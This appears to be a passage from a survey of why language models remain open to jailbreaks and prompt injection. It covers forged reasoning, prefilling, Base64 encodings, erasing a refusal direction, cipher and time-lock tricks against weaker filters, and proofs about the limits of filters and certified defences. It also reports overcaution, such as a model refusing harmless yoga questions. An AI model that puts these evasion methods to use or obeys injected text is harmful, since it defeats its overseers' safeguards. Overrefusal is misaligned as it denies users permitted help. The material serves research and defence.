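The assistant at Omar's travel agency receives the agency's rules, Omar's request and the stranger's email as a single sequence of tokens. Role markers separate them, but the model has to learn what the markers mean. Ye and colleagues tested whether models rely on the markers or on something else.

Researchers put the same passages of web text inside five kinds of marker: system, user, reasoning, answer and tool. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to tell from a model's activations which marker surrounded a passage. Because the words never changed, the probe could learn only the effect of the markers.

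The researchers ran the probe on a conversation about gardening in GPT-OSS-20B. On average, it gave the model's reasoning an 85% chance of being reasoning. The figure was 83% when they deleted all the markers and 85% when they marked the whole conversation as the user's words. The style of the text had the same internal effect as the marker, and outweighed it when the two disagreed. In four open models, text that sounded like a user still scored 76–88% as user text when its markers labelled it as tool output, so an email that sounds like Omar can register as text from Omar.

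Attackers can exploit this by adding fake reasoning to a harmful request, written in the style of the target model's own. Ye and colleagues tried this on six OpenAI models that had complied with at most 4% of the requests in ordinary tests, and the forgeries succeeded about 60% of the time on average. Their success depended far more on style than on argument. Absurd excuses (such as the colour of the user's shirt) worked about as well as plausible ones, but when another model reworded the forgeries and kept their arguments, success fell from 61% to 10%.

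Ordinary prompt injections followed the same pattern. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent upload a secret file, only the text around the command varied. Attacks succeeded 2% of the time when the probe rated the command least like user text, and 70% when it rated it most like user text.

The shared sequence can't be the whole explanation. Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 3.6 Flash both receive their input as one sequence, yet Argon withstood far more of Kurakin and colleagues' attacks. Ye and colleagues would probably attribute this to memorisation, in which a model learns to recognise more attacks without getting better at tracking who wrote what. They argue that a model defended this way will also be less likely to comply when its user asks it to upload a file, because it treats every such request as suspect. But they probed only four open models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters, so the newest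 closed models may be better at telling who wrote what.

### Helpfulness pulls against refusal

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed competing objectives as an explanation for jailbreaks, and researchers still use it. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. An attacker can write a prompt in which refusing would go against the model's other training.

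Wei and colleagues tested this on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, two of the strongest models of early 2023. In one attack, they told the model to open its answer with an enthusiastic phrase. The model's training favours following this instruction because it is harmless, and a refusal rarely follows such an opening in ordinary text. When they replaced the phrase with "Hello!", GPT-4 no longer gave the harmful answers. In another attack, they told the model not to use the words that refusals usually contain. When they reversed these rules to encourage apologies, the attack never worked.

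Omar's story about the play works in a similar way, because a good assistant would normally help with a play. Penn Today's *How basic persuasion can bypass AI safeguards* (2026) describes Wharton business school research on models, including GPT-5 mini, from three leading companies. Lennart Meincke, one of the researchers, said people can get past the models' protections with basic persuasion techniques.

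"Competing objectives" is a rather loose explanation, because almost any successful jailbreak can be described as helpfulness overriding safety. Wei and colleagues' comparisons show that the wording of these attacks mattered, but not that two separate objectives were at work inside the model.

Developers can reduce the conflict between helpfulness and safety by letting a safeguard classifier decide which messages to block, since the classifier doesn't have to be helpful. But they face the same trade-off when they choose how readily it should block messages. Claude Fable 5, for example, refused some users' harmless questions.

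### Refusal training covers less than the model can do

A model learns from a huge, varied collection of text, but its refusal training uses far fewer examples. Wei and colleagues called the resulting gap mismatched generalisation. Their clearest example was Base64, a way of writing data as a string of letters and digits. Large models had learned to read Base64 from internet text, but their refusal training had probably included few or no requests written in it. GPT-4 followed harmful instructions in Base64 that it would have refused in English.

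Attacks based on competing objectives and mismatched generalisation succeeded on more than 96% of the prompts Wei and colleagues evaluated. They also succeeded on all 32 prompts in a set adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red teaming, although the companies had used such prompts to guide their safety training. Wei and colleagues concluded that safeguards need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. For example, a weak filter can't block a message in a cipher that only the model can read.

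Developers have since closed much of this gap. In the Italian study of Claude models, fixed disguises such as encodings almost never worked. But an attacker can still combine disguises, and there are far more combinations than examples in any training set. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tested combinations of techniques that a model could resist individually, and reports that the results support Wei and colleagues' explanation.

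FAR.AI failed to find a universal jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which suggests that good safeguards can also cover many combinations. This result is partly due to filters, so it is weaker evidence about how much refusal training alone can cover.

### Refusal may depend on the first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues found that refusal training mostly changed how an answer began (*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, 2024). They compared how chat models and the same models before safety training predicted each token of a harmful answer, and most of the difference was in the first few tokens.

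A little arithmetic explains why a shallow change can look like safety. The probability that a model gives a harmful answer h to a request x is a product, with one factor for each token:

P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(h₂ | x, h₁) × P(h₃ | x, h₁, h₂) × …

The probability of a harmful answer is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it, so training can make the answer very unlikely by lowering only the first token's probability. If the chance of a compliant first token falls from 50% to 0.01%, the harmful answer becomes 5,000 times less likely. But an attacker who can supply that token bypasses the whole improvement, because the probabilities of the later tokens haven't changed.

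Qi and colleagues also tried the reverse, making the version of Llama-2-7B without safety training begin each answer with a short refusal. Without these openings, the model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of requests; the most effective opening cut the rate to 2.1%. A model trained only to predict text can already continue a refusal, so safety training needs to do little more than make it start one.

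The researchers started the chat model's answer with the first few tokens of a harmful one, a technique called prefilling, and the model often continued it. They then trained the model on 256 examples in which the answer starts out compliant and abruptly changes to a refusal, mixed with ordinary examples to keep the model useful. The table shows attack success rates on the same set of harmful requests.

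| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Before the extra training | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Prefilling 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG suffix | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Varying the sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

Shallow refusal evidently explains most of the success of prefilling attacks. It explains only part of the success of GCG attacks, because half of them still worked after the training.

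Refusal is easy to remove partly because it depends heavily on the first few tokens of an answer. When Qi and colleagues trained a chat model on 100 harmful examples, six updates to its weights raised the rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%, and its behaviour changed most in those first few tokens. A training method that limited how much the opening tokens could change kept the final rate to 4.6%, compared with 88.9% under ordinary training. A company can impose that limit on customers who train its models through its own service, but not on someone who has downloaded the weights.

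### Why training stays near the surface

Qi and colleagues suggested that ordinary training rarely shows a model how to recover once it has begun a harmful answer. People who write example answers don't start explaining how to build a bomb and then refuse, and a model that learns from its own answers will seldom produce such a start once it has learned to refuse.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add a mathematical reason. When a model learns by imitating an example, training pushes up the score of the correct next token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. At the start of a refusal, p might be 0.05, so 1 − p is 0.95. After an opening apology, the rest of the refusal is predictable. If p is 0.99, 1 − p is only 0.01, and training barely changes the later tokens.

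Lyu and colleagues prove a version of this for a model that becomes almost certain of each later token. Real models don't reach that point. In two Llama models, the average token probability rose steeply after the first few tokens but settled nearer 0.5, which would leave about half the training signal. The theorem is therefore a good explanation of why training is shallow, but probably not a complete one.

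Their account also suggests that depth is the wrong goal. If a model tends to continue whatever text is already there, an attacker could redirect it at any point. Lyu and colleagues inserted a short harmful passage into the middle of a refusal and found that the model could switch to a harmful answer even after many tokens of refusing. They then trained models to recover from the worst of several insertions, which made this attack less successful.

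### Is refusal still shallow?

Most open-weight models were vulnerable in early 2026 to prefill attacks, in which the attacker writes the opening of the model's answer. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, tried 23 kinds of opening on 50 models. For most of the large recent models, the most effective kind got harmful answers to more than 90% of 179 requests, mainly about weapons of mass destruction. With all 23 kinds available, success approached 100% for nearly every model. That count is generous because the attacker had 115 attempts at each request. With as many attempts but no prefilling, DeepSeek-R1 still gave harmful answers to 83% of the requests.

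Prefilling is a problem mainly for open-weight models, because a company that runs its own model can stop users from writing the start of the answer. But closed models can have the same weakness. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) found in *Any-Depth Alignment* that Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time once 100 tokens of a harmful answer were prefilled, even though it resisted shorter prefills much better than other models did.

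Zhang and colleagues also found a simple remedy. Partway through an answer, they inserted the markers that normally open the assistant's turn. Models have learned to either refuse or comply at those markers, so inserting them triggered that choice again. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate rose above 95%, even after 500 tokens of a harmful answer. In open models, a probe that read the activations at the inserted markers detected nearly all harmful answers, up to 2,500 tokens in. The probe also cut the average success rate of GCG, PAIR, TAP and a similar attack to below 3%, although an attacker who knew about it could try to fool it as well.

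Other training methods also affect more than the first few tokens of a response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes training in stages, which suppressed harmful tokens about three times as strongly as standard training, including well into the answer. *ShallowDefend* (2026) has the model assess the request before it replies, and finds that the effect of training spreads across the assessment instead of being concentrated in the first few tokens. Shallow refusal therefore results from how developers have usually trained models, which they can change. However, *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) calls deep alignment an open challenge.

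### A direction for refusal

Another group of researchers looked for refusal inside the model. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran 13 open chat models on harmful and harmless instructions and averaged the activations for each kind. The difference between the two averages defines a direction:

r = (average activations on harmful instructions) − (average activations on harmless ones)

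To erase this direction, they removed the part of every activation x that lay along it:

x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂

where r̂ is r scaled to length 1. The models then answered most of the harmful requests they had refused before. When the researchers added r instead, the models refused harmless requests. One declined to list the benefits of yoga on the ground that yoga could be dangerous.

Someone with the weights can build this change into the model permanently, without further training. How well it works can depend on the system prompt. The altered Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of requests without the usual system prompt, but only 22.6% with it. Arditi and colleagues also found that adversarial suffixes weaken the signal along this direction, so the finding is also relevant to attacks that users can make by typing.

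In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) later used gradients to search for directions and found several that controlled refusal independently, rather than just one. They also found cones, which are regions of activation space in which every direction affects refusal.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of incomplete questions and of requests for professional advice. Their directions were clearly different, with a typical similarity of 0.4 to 0.6 on a scale where 1 means identical. But adding any of them had nearly the same effect, making the model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. The choice of direction mainly affected how it refused. After the researchers erased the safety direction, models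 rarely refused on safety grounds, but they still refused roughly 30–50% of requests that were incomplete, unanswerable or beyond their abilities. The original finding therefore largely holds for safety refusals, in that a single direction can control them, but it doesn't describe everything the model does when it refuses.

A more useful revision separates recognising harm from refusing. *Minionese* (2026) reports that Zhao and colleagues found one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal. Some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful. *HARC* (2026) suggests that certain attacks succeed by exploiting the gap between the two. This would explain why probes can catch harmful answers that the model doesn't refuse to give, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiments and Anthropic's newest safeguards.

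These studies directly change a model's internals, mostly in open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. They show that someone with the weights can switch refusal off, but they are weaker evidence about why a prompt-based attack succeeds on a much larger closed model.

### Similar models share weaknesses

*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) found that a jailbreak is more likely to transfer from one model to another when it is stronger on the original model and when the two models represent the same text more similarly.

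To test the effect of similarity, they then trained the original model to imitate the target's answers to harmless prompts. Attacks developed on the imitator transferred better to the target. This supports the suspicion of GCG's creators that their suffixes transferred well to GPT models because Vicuna had been trained on ChatGPT's answers. It also means a company can't prevent such imitation just by blocking harmful answers, because harmless ones are enough.

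Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks reflect a deeper flaw in how models represent text, beyond the narrow coverage of refusal training. This conclusion doesn't quite follow, because two similar models may also have similar gaps in their refusal training, and attacks would then transfer between them for the reason Wei and colleagues gave.

Transfer often fails, too. In Hofer and colleagues' tests, injections developed on small open models didn't work on GPT-5, and in public competitions attacks transferred far better from robust models to weak ones than the other way. Shared weaknesses make attacks easier to develop and help them spread, but a model that shared none would still have its own. Developers may also be able to use transfer. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) investigates whether small models can screen prompts before they reach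 a larger one.

### The defender has to cover every input

A developer wants a model to behave well on every input, while an attacker needs only one input that makes it misbehave. There are roughly 10⁹⁰ possible 20-token suffixes that an attacker could add to a prompt. If training stopped all but one in 10⁸⁰ of them from working, ten billion would still work.

Rando and colleagues point out that even defending image classifiers against small pixel changes remains largely unsolved after a decade. Attacks on language models are rarely restricted to small changes. An attacker with the weights may even damage the model's other abilities, as long as it still outputs the information they want. Without a precise limit on attacks or a precise definition of harm, Rando and colleagues see little hope of a defence with a mathematical guarantee.

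However, a working input is a danger only if somebody can find it. If ten billion of 10⁹⁰ possible suffixes work, it is impossible to find one by guessing. Search methods succeed because they use the model's responses to measure whether they are getting closer. Defenders can therefore gain a lot by hiding that feedback or closing attackers' accounts.

Rando and colleagues also record the opposing view that jailbreaks may be easier to prevent than errors in image classification. A classifier must still recognise a stop sign when someone has tampered with the picture, but a language model can refuse to explain nerve gas in every context. Output filters can therefore look for the dangerous content and ignore how the attacker obtained it. The argument is weaker for the email assistant, because Omar sometimes wants it to forward a customer list.

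### Does the fault lie in text or in the transformer?

Models that accept images or sound are no safer than text-only models, which suggests that attacks don't depend on the peculiarities of written language. *From LLMs to MLLMs* (2024) attributes jailbreaks of models that accept images to the same competing objectives and narrow safety training, and Best-of-N worked on altered images and speech as well as on text.

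Images can make an attacker's job easier, because small changes to many numbers add up. A colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers. Suppose an attacker wants to lower L, the quantity that falls as the model becomes more likely to produce a chosen output, and may change each number by at most ε. If gᵢ is the gradient for number i, the best small change lowers L by about

ε × (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|)

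The usual limit of 8/255 is about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the gradients average 0.001 in size, L falls by about 4.7, which makes an unlikely output about 110 times as likely. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and shift L by only about 0.01. After each small step, the attacker can recompute the gradient and take another. The gradient is a poor guide to the effect of replacing a token, because that is a large jump.

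*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) found that the gradient attacks of the time were unreliable on text, but that altered images easily made models produce text they had been trained to avoid. However, an attacker needs the model's weights to compute these gradients, or a similar model on which to create altered images that also work on the target.

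Attacks also work on systems that generate images or control robots. In *SneakyPrompt* (2023), Yang, Hui and colleagues used reinforcement learning to replace words in a prompt until it got past the safety filters of image generators, including DALL·E 2. In 2024, Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues introduced RoboPAIR, which adapts PAIR to robots controlled by a language model. It added a check that the robot could carry out the resulting commands, and got all three systems they tested, including a commercial robot dog, to accept harmful ones. Because each robot took its commands through a language model, this result tells us more about how far the harm can extend than about why the attacks work.

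The vulnerability doesn't depend on the transformer architecture either. Researchers found adversarial examples for image classifiers and even simple spam filters years before transformers existed, although misclassifying an input is a different failure from following instructions from an untrusted source.

A closer comparison is Mamba, a language model design that replaces attention, the transformer's method of looking back over earlier text, with a running summary. Ye and colleagues found role confusion in Nemotron-3, which consists largely of Mamba layers. Qwen3-Next also replaces most of its attention layers with a kind of running summary, and the most effective kind of prefilling in Struppek and colleagues' tests worked on more than 90% of requests to its standard version. Both models keep some attention layers, so a pure Mamba model could behave differently. But none of the causes above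 requires attention, and a pure Mamba model would still read instructions and data in one sequence, predict the next token and learn refusal from examples.

### Are more capable models more robust?

More capable models aren't reliably harder to attack. Wei and colleagues predicted in 2023 that larger models would still have competing objectives, and that their new abilities could create new gaps in refusal training. For example, a model can follow harmful instructions written in Base64 only if it can read Base64. Struppek and colleagues found that larger models were about as vulnerable to prefilling as smaller ones in the same family, except in one family where the larger models were more vulnerable. In the 2026 competition, a model's score on science questions was only weakly related to its robustness.

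Reasoning can help because a model may detect a problem before it answers. The reasoning version of Qwen3-Next resisted prefilling better than the standard version, although at least one prefilled opening still worked on 75% of requests. But *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) found that some reasoning models become more likely to refuse as they reason, and that this tendency then drops just before they answer. It traced the drop to particular attention heads, which carry information from earlier text.

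The most robust models of 2026 are also among the most capable, but the two traits may be less closely linked than this suggests, because the developers of these models have also spent the most on training against attacks. More capable models are also better at writing attacks, so improvements in capability help attackers as well as defenders.

### Which causes could developers remove?

Shallow refusal looks the easiest to fix because several training methods already reduce it. Developers can also widen refusal training by generating examples in many languages, encodings and styles, although they can't anticipate every combination.

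Fixing role confusion may require changes to the model's design. Ye and colleagues list proposals that add information about origin to each token's internal representation, so that an email would carry a label its author couldn't imitate. Their probes could test whether such a label changes how the model represents the text. Even with a perfect label, the model would still have to decide how to treat the email, because an assistant sometimes has to act on what an email says.

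The conflict between helping and refusing is harder to remove. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained three small open models to refuse by three methods. The results for Gemma-2-9B show the trade-off most clearly:

| Safety training | Jailbreaks that worked | Harmless but suspicious-looking requests refused |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 59.1% | 0.4% |
| Imitating example answers | 44.2% | 36.0% |
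| Imitating answers that include reasoning | 38.6% | 0.8% |
| Comparing better and worse answers | 3.4% | 31.6% |

Training on comparisons stopped nearly all the jailbreaks but made the model refuse almost a third of the harmless requests. Training with reasoning avoided those refusals but let through more than a third of the jailbreaks. The safety training in the first row did badly on both counts, so better methods can clearly improve the trade-off. But none of the three methods met all of Nguyen and colleagues' goals: refusal that didn't depend on a few fragile components, no loss of general ability, and behaviour that developers could correct with small edits.

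Developers could make attacks less likely to transfer between models by making the models less alike, but they have little reason to give up training data and methods that work. Training can make successful attacks rarer and harder to find, but it can't reduce the number of possible inputs. To do more, developers have to restrict what users may send or what the system may do in response.

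## Is complete protection provably impossible?

A model could in principle behave well on every possible input, so the huge number of inputs doesn't prove that complete protection is impossible. However, several theorems show that certain kinds of defence must fail. Each theorem describes a simplified model or filter, so its relevance to a real product depends on how well its assumptions fit the product.

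### How a prompt brings out rare behaviour

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a language model as a mixture of a well-behaved source of text and a badly behaved one. The probability that the model produces a text s is

P(s) = α × P₋(s) + (1 − α) × P₊(s)

where P₋ is the badly behaved component, P₊ is the well-behaved one, and α is the weight of the bad component before anyone has typed a prompt. Safety training can make α tiny. But a prompt acts as evidence about which component is writing, and it changes the weights by Bayes' rule:

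odds of the bad component after prompt s = α / (1 − α) × P₋(s) / P₊(s)

Suppose α is one in a million, and an attacker writes sentences that are each ten times as likely to come from the bad component as from the good one.

| Sentences in the prompt | Weight of the bad component |
|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.0001% |
| 2 | 0.01% |
| 4 | 1% |
| 6 | 50% |
| 8 | 99% |

If further training cut α to one in a billion, the attacker would need only three more sentences.

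The theorem makes two main assumptions. The bad component must stay bad whatever the prompt, and each sentence drawn from it must add more than some fixed amount β, on average, to the logarithm of P₋(s) / P₊(s). There is then a prompt of about

(1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

sentences that brings the model's average behaviour, scored from −1 to 1, within ε of the bad component's.

The proof uses texts of k sentences drawn from the bad component. The logarithm of the ratio averages more than βk over these texts, so it must exceed βk for at least one of them. Using that text as the prompt multiplies the odds by more than e^(βk), which outweighs any α above zero once k is large enough. In the example above, β is ln 10, or about 2.3, and the formula gives eight sentences for ε = 0.1.

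Wolf and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-13B-Chat. They couldn't extract an actual bad component from the model, so they trained a second copy of it to be disagreeable and used that copy's sentences as prompts. The original model turned disagreeable after roughly three sentences, close to what the theory predicted. Adding a system prompt with instructions to behave well delayed the change by about one sentence.

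The formula gives a prompt length that is sufficient for an attack, but shorter prompts may also work, so it doesn't set a minimum on the effort an attacker needs. It also doesn't cover filters outside the model. Wolf and colleagues suggest that limiting prompt length could offer some protection.

The assumption about β is the easiest to question. If a model has seen many conversations in which a user writes something vile and the assistant answers politely, a vile prompt is no longer strong evidence that the assistant will be vile too. Such training could make β shrink as the prompt gets longer, and if it shrinks fast enough, the guarantee no longer holds. The experiment also measured only the model's manner, and sounding disagreeable is much easier than giving correct instructions for a weapon.

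### Why a filter can't always judge meaning

A developer might accept that the model will sometimes misbehave and rely on a filter to catch the bad answers. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) gives three arguments that filtering by meaning can't be perfect.

One argument for impossibility comes from the theory of computation. A question is undecidable if no program can answer it correctly in every case. The classic example is the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will ever finish running. A perfect filter that could determine whether any program would ever delete the user's files would solve this problem. For any program M, we could write a new program that runs M in isolation and then deletes the files. The new program deletes them only if M finishes, so the filter would also determine whether M finishes. Since no program can do this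 for every M, the perfect filter cannot exist. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this result to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

Glukhov and colleagues accept that this result doesn't strictly apply to real systems, which have limited memory and produce answers of limited length. A filter can also block any program it can't verify as harmless. It will then reject some harmless programs, but a bank's email assistant may have little need to send programs.

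The argument about codes does cover answers of limited length. Suppose the model can apply any reversible code that a user describes. For any forbidden text x and permitted text y, some code turns x into y. A user who knows the code can read y as x, so a filter that blocks every text from which a user might recover x must also block y. The same is true of every other permitted text, so the filter must block either everything or nothing.

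This sets an extreme standard, under which "See you on Monday" would be forbidden because somebody might have a code in which it stands for a recipe for nerve gas. But a code built to turn that one recipe into that one message would have to contain the recipe, so the user would already know it. A real attacker needs a general method such as encryption, and the output of ordinary encryption looks scrambled, which a filter can notice. The proof also assumes that the filter sees only the answer. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the proof fails for filters that also read the prompt, as Anthropic's newer classifiers do.

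The remaining argument concerns mosaic prompts, which split a harmful request into harmless parts. Ransomware, for example, consists largely of ordinary functions, such as one that encrypts files. A user can request these functions in separate conversations and combine them afterwards. No filter can detect this from a single answer, because each answer is harmless on its own.

In the most extreme version, the filter allows only two answers, such as "yes" and "no", and the user asks for a forbidden text one binary digit at a time. At eight digits per character, a 2,000-character text would take 16,000 conversations, which would give the provider plenty of time to notice. The model would also have to use the same text in every conversation. Milder versions are more realistic, but the user must know which parts to ask for and how they fit together.

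None of these arguments includes an estimate of the resources an attack would require. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat the problem as one of computer security, where access controls and user monitoring reduce risks that nobody can eliminate.

### Hiding a request from a weaker filter

Safeguard classifiers are usually much smaller than the models they protect, because running a second large model on every message would be slow and expensive. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) use cryptography to show how an attacker could exploit this difference.

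The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve. The maker picks two secret prime numbers, p and q, and publishes their product n along with a number r. The solution is the remainder when r^(2ᵗ) is divided by n. For someone who doesn't know p and q, the only known practical method is to square r, take the remainder after dividing by n, and repeat both steps on each result, for a total of t squarings. Extra computers don't help, because each squaring depends on the result of the previous one.

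With n = 77, r = 2 and t = 10, a solver squares ten times and gets 16. The maker can take a shortcut because they know that 77 = 7 × 11. The exponent, 2¹⁰ = 1,024, leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, so the maker only has to calculate 2⁴ = 16. Real puzzles use primes so large that nobody can work them out from n.

The attack then has three steps:

1. The attacker encrypts a forbidden request, with the puzzle's solution as the key.
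2. A language model normally uses random numbers to choose its words. The attacker has one write an innocent-looking prompt, but replaces the random numbers with the puzzle and the encrypted request.
3. The target model recovers those numbers from the prompt, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out.

The puzzle and the encrypted request look random to a filter without time to solve the puzzle, so the filter can't distinguish the prompt from an innocent one. A fast filter that could do so would also provide a fast way to distinguish such puzzles from random numbers. The proof assumes that no such method exists, an assumption based on decades of experience in cryptography.

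The theorem shows that there is a model for which every filter much weaker than the model fails, but it doesn't show this for any model now on sale. The target in the proof looks for hidden puzzles and obeys whatever it finds, which Ball and colleagues admit is contrived. They argue that an outside filter should still work for any model, since the people who build the filter may not know what is inside the model. They also point out that in 2016 attackers stole more than $60 million in the cryptocurrency Ethereum through a flaw that had once seemed equally artificial. Attacking a model like the one in the proof would take little effort, but the theorem gives no estimate of the effort needed for other models.

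The theorem also applies only to filters that are much weaker than the model. If the model can take t steps, the filter must take far fewer than t^ε, for some ε between 0 and 1. For example, if ε were ½ and the model could take a trillion steps, the theorem would cover only filters that take far fewer than a million. The revised version of the paper, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), concludes that filtering takes resources comparable to the model's own. The theorem doesn't establish this, because it doesn't rule out a filter with a tenth of the model's computing power.

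Other versions of the theorem cover filters at least as strong as the model, but they need further assumptions. In one, the model and the attacker share a secret key, which would require someone to have built the model to cooperate with the attacker. Another, for output filters, assumes that working out the harm in an answer takes longer than the filter has. This could apply to a complicated business plan with bad consequences years later, but it is less relevant to a bomb recipe in plain English, which a filter can read as easily as the user can.

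The paper's experiments used simple ciphers in place of time-lock puzzles. Llama Guard, a small filter from Meta, missed 34% of 1,097 known jailbreak prompts as written and 88% when they were encoded with a cipher that shifts each letter along the alphabet. Ball and colleagues also describe later work that used a similar idea to jailbreak commercial models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attackers can therefore exploit the gap between a small filter and a large model. But the ciphers were visible in the prompts, so a filter could have learned to block them, whereas the attack in the proof hides the request in ordinary text. The Llama Guard results also don't measure whether a model then gave a harmful answer.

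None of these theorems covers a filter that reads the model's internal activations, as Anthropic's newest safeguards do. Ball and colleagues therefore argue that government auditors should have access to model weights.

### A limit on rewriting prompts

Some defences rewrite a suspicious prompt before the model sees it. *The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) proves that no such defence can simultaneously leave safe prompts unchanged, give similar rewrites to similar prompts, and make every prompt safe.

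Suppose each prompt has a danger score, and scores below 0.5 are safe. The defence must leave safe prompts unchanged. Now take a series of safe prompts, scoring 0.4, 0.49, 0.499 and so on, that get closer and closer to a prompt that scores exactly 0.5. If similar prompts get similar rewrites, the defence must leave the prompt at 0.5 unchanged too. Its score is not below the limit, so the defence has failed to make every prompt safe. The full proof, which Bhatt and colleagues checked by computer, shows that such a prompt must exist whenever the space of prompts is connected, meaning all in one piece.

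A prompt exactly on the limit is not very dangerous. Showing that clearly dangerous prompts also get through requires a further assumption about how steeply danger rises near the limit. Real text also changes in discrete steps, from one token to another. The paper's version of the theorem for discrete prompts shows only that a defence which makes everything safe must turn some different prompts into the same one. That seems a minor drawback if the defence replaces a request for nerve gas with a harmless question. The theorem also doesn't apply to filters that block a prompt, to output filters or to safety training.

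### What certified defences guarantee

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack of a specified kind will beat it. Such a proof is compatible with the impossibility results because it covers only some possible attacks.

Erase-and-check, from *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023), has the simplest proof. It protects against an attacker who adds tokens to the end of a harmful request, as GCG does. The defence runs a safety filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to a chosen limit. It blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of these versions. If the attacker added no more tokens than the limit, one of the versions is the original request, so the defence blocks any request that the filter would have flagged on its own.

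The proof offers no protection if the filter misses the plain request or the attacker rewords it. A limit of 20 tokens also means 21 checks for every prompt. If the filter wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts, and its mistakes on the different versions were independent, the defence would block 19% of harmless prompts. The real figure would probably be lower, because the versions are so similar, but *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* reports that accuracy on safe prompts falls as the limit rises. Protecting against tokens scattered through the prompt can take far more checks, because there are about 5 × 10²⁰ ways to remove 20 tokens from a prompt of 100.

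Randomised smoothing began with image classifiers. The defender adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies them all and takes the most common answer. A small change to the original image can't shift the vote by much, so the defender can prove how large a change the classifier will withstand. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) explains that this proof doesn't carry over directly to language models, because numerical noise has no clear meaning for tokens.

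SmoothLLM, a version for text, randomly changes some of the characters in each of N copies of a prompt and goes by how the model responds to most of them. If each copy independently defeats the attack with probability a, the probability that at least half of them do is

Σ C(N, t) × aᵗ × (1 − a)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed over every t from N/2 (rounded up) to N

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives the formal proof. With 11 copies and a = 80%, the vote stops the attack 98.8% of the time. With a = 40%, it does so only 25% of the time, which is worse than using a single altered copy.

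To calculate a in advance, the proof assumes that an attack always fails once at least k characters of its suffix have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that this rarely holds in practice. In tests with GCG and PAIR, the attacks' success rate fell gradually as more characters changed. The paper therefore replaces the assumption with a probability of failure estimated from data, which gives a more realistic but weaker guarantee. Persuasive text can remain readable despite many typing errors, and Best-of-N even uses random misspellings to attack.

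*Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) notes that such certificates depend on where the attacker's text is and how easily it breaks. Attacks that rewrite the whole request, such as PAIR and TAP, may not meet those conditions. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) extends the method with a theoretical analysis of smoothing defences in general, and reports that its own defence also works against adaptive attacks.

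### Impossible in principle or expensive in practice

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, November 2026) shows more precisely what the argument from undecidability rules out. The paper calls a filter exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. For a model that could produce any finite text, an exact filter exists if and only if some program can decide, for every text, whether it is forbidden. If no program can, every filter makes infinitely many mistakes, and a filter that blocks every forbidden text must also block infinitely many permitted ones.

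Amer and colleagues prove that a filter's mistakes can be rare in practice even if there are infinitely many of them. Their filter uses a finite list of outputs that covers 99.9% of what the model produces in ordinary use. It passes the permitted outputs on the list and blocks everything else, so it never passes a forbidden output and blocks a permitted one less than 0.1% of the time. Nobody could write out such a list for a real chatbot, which makes the construction about as impractical as the puzzle-solving model in Ball and colleagues' proof. But it shows that undecidability alone doesn't force a filter to make frequent mistakes.

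Every real product limits the length of its answers, so only finitely many outputs are possible and an exact filter must exist. This is compatible with Glukhov and colleagues' argument about codes because the two results use different definitions of "forbidden". Amer and colleagues use a fixed list of texts, whereas for Glukhov and colleagues, whether a text is forbidden depends on what the reader can decode from it.

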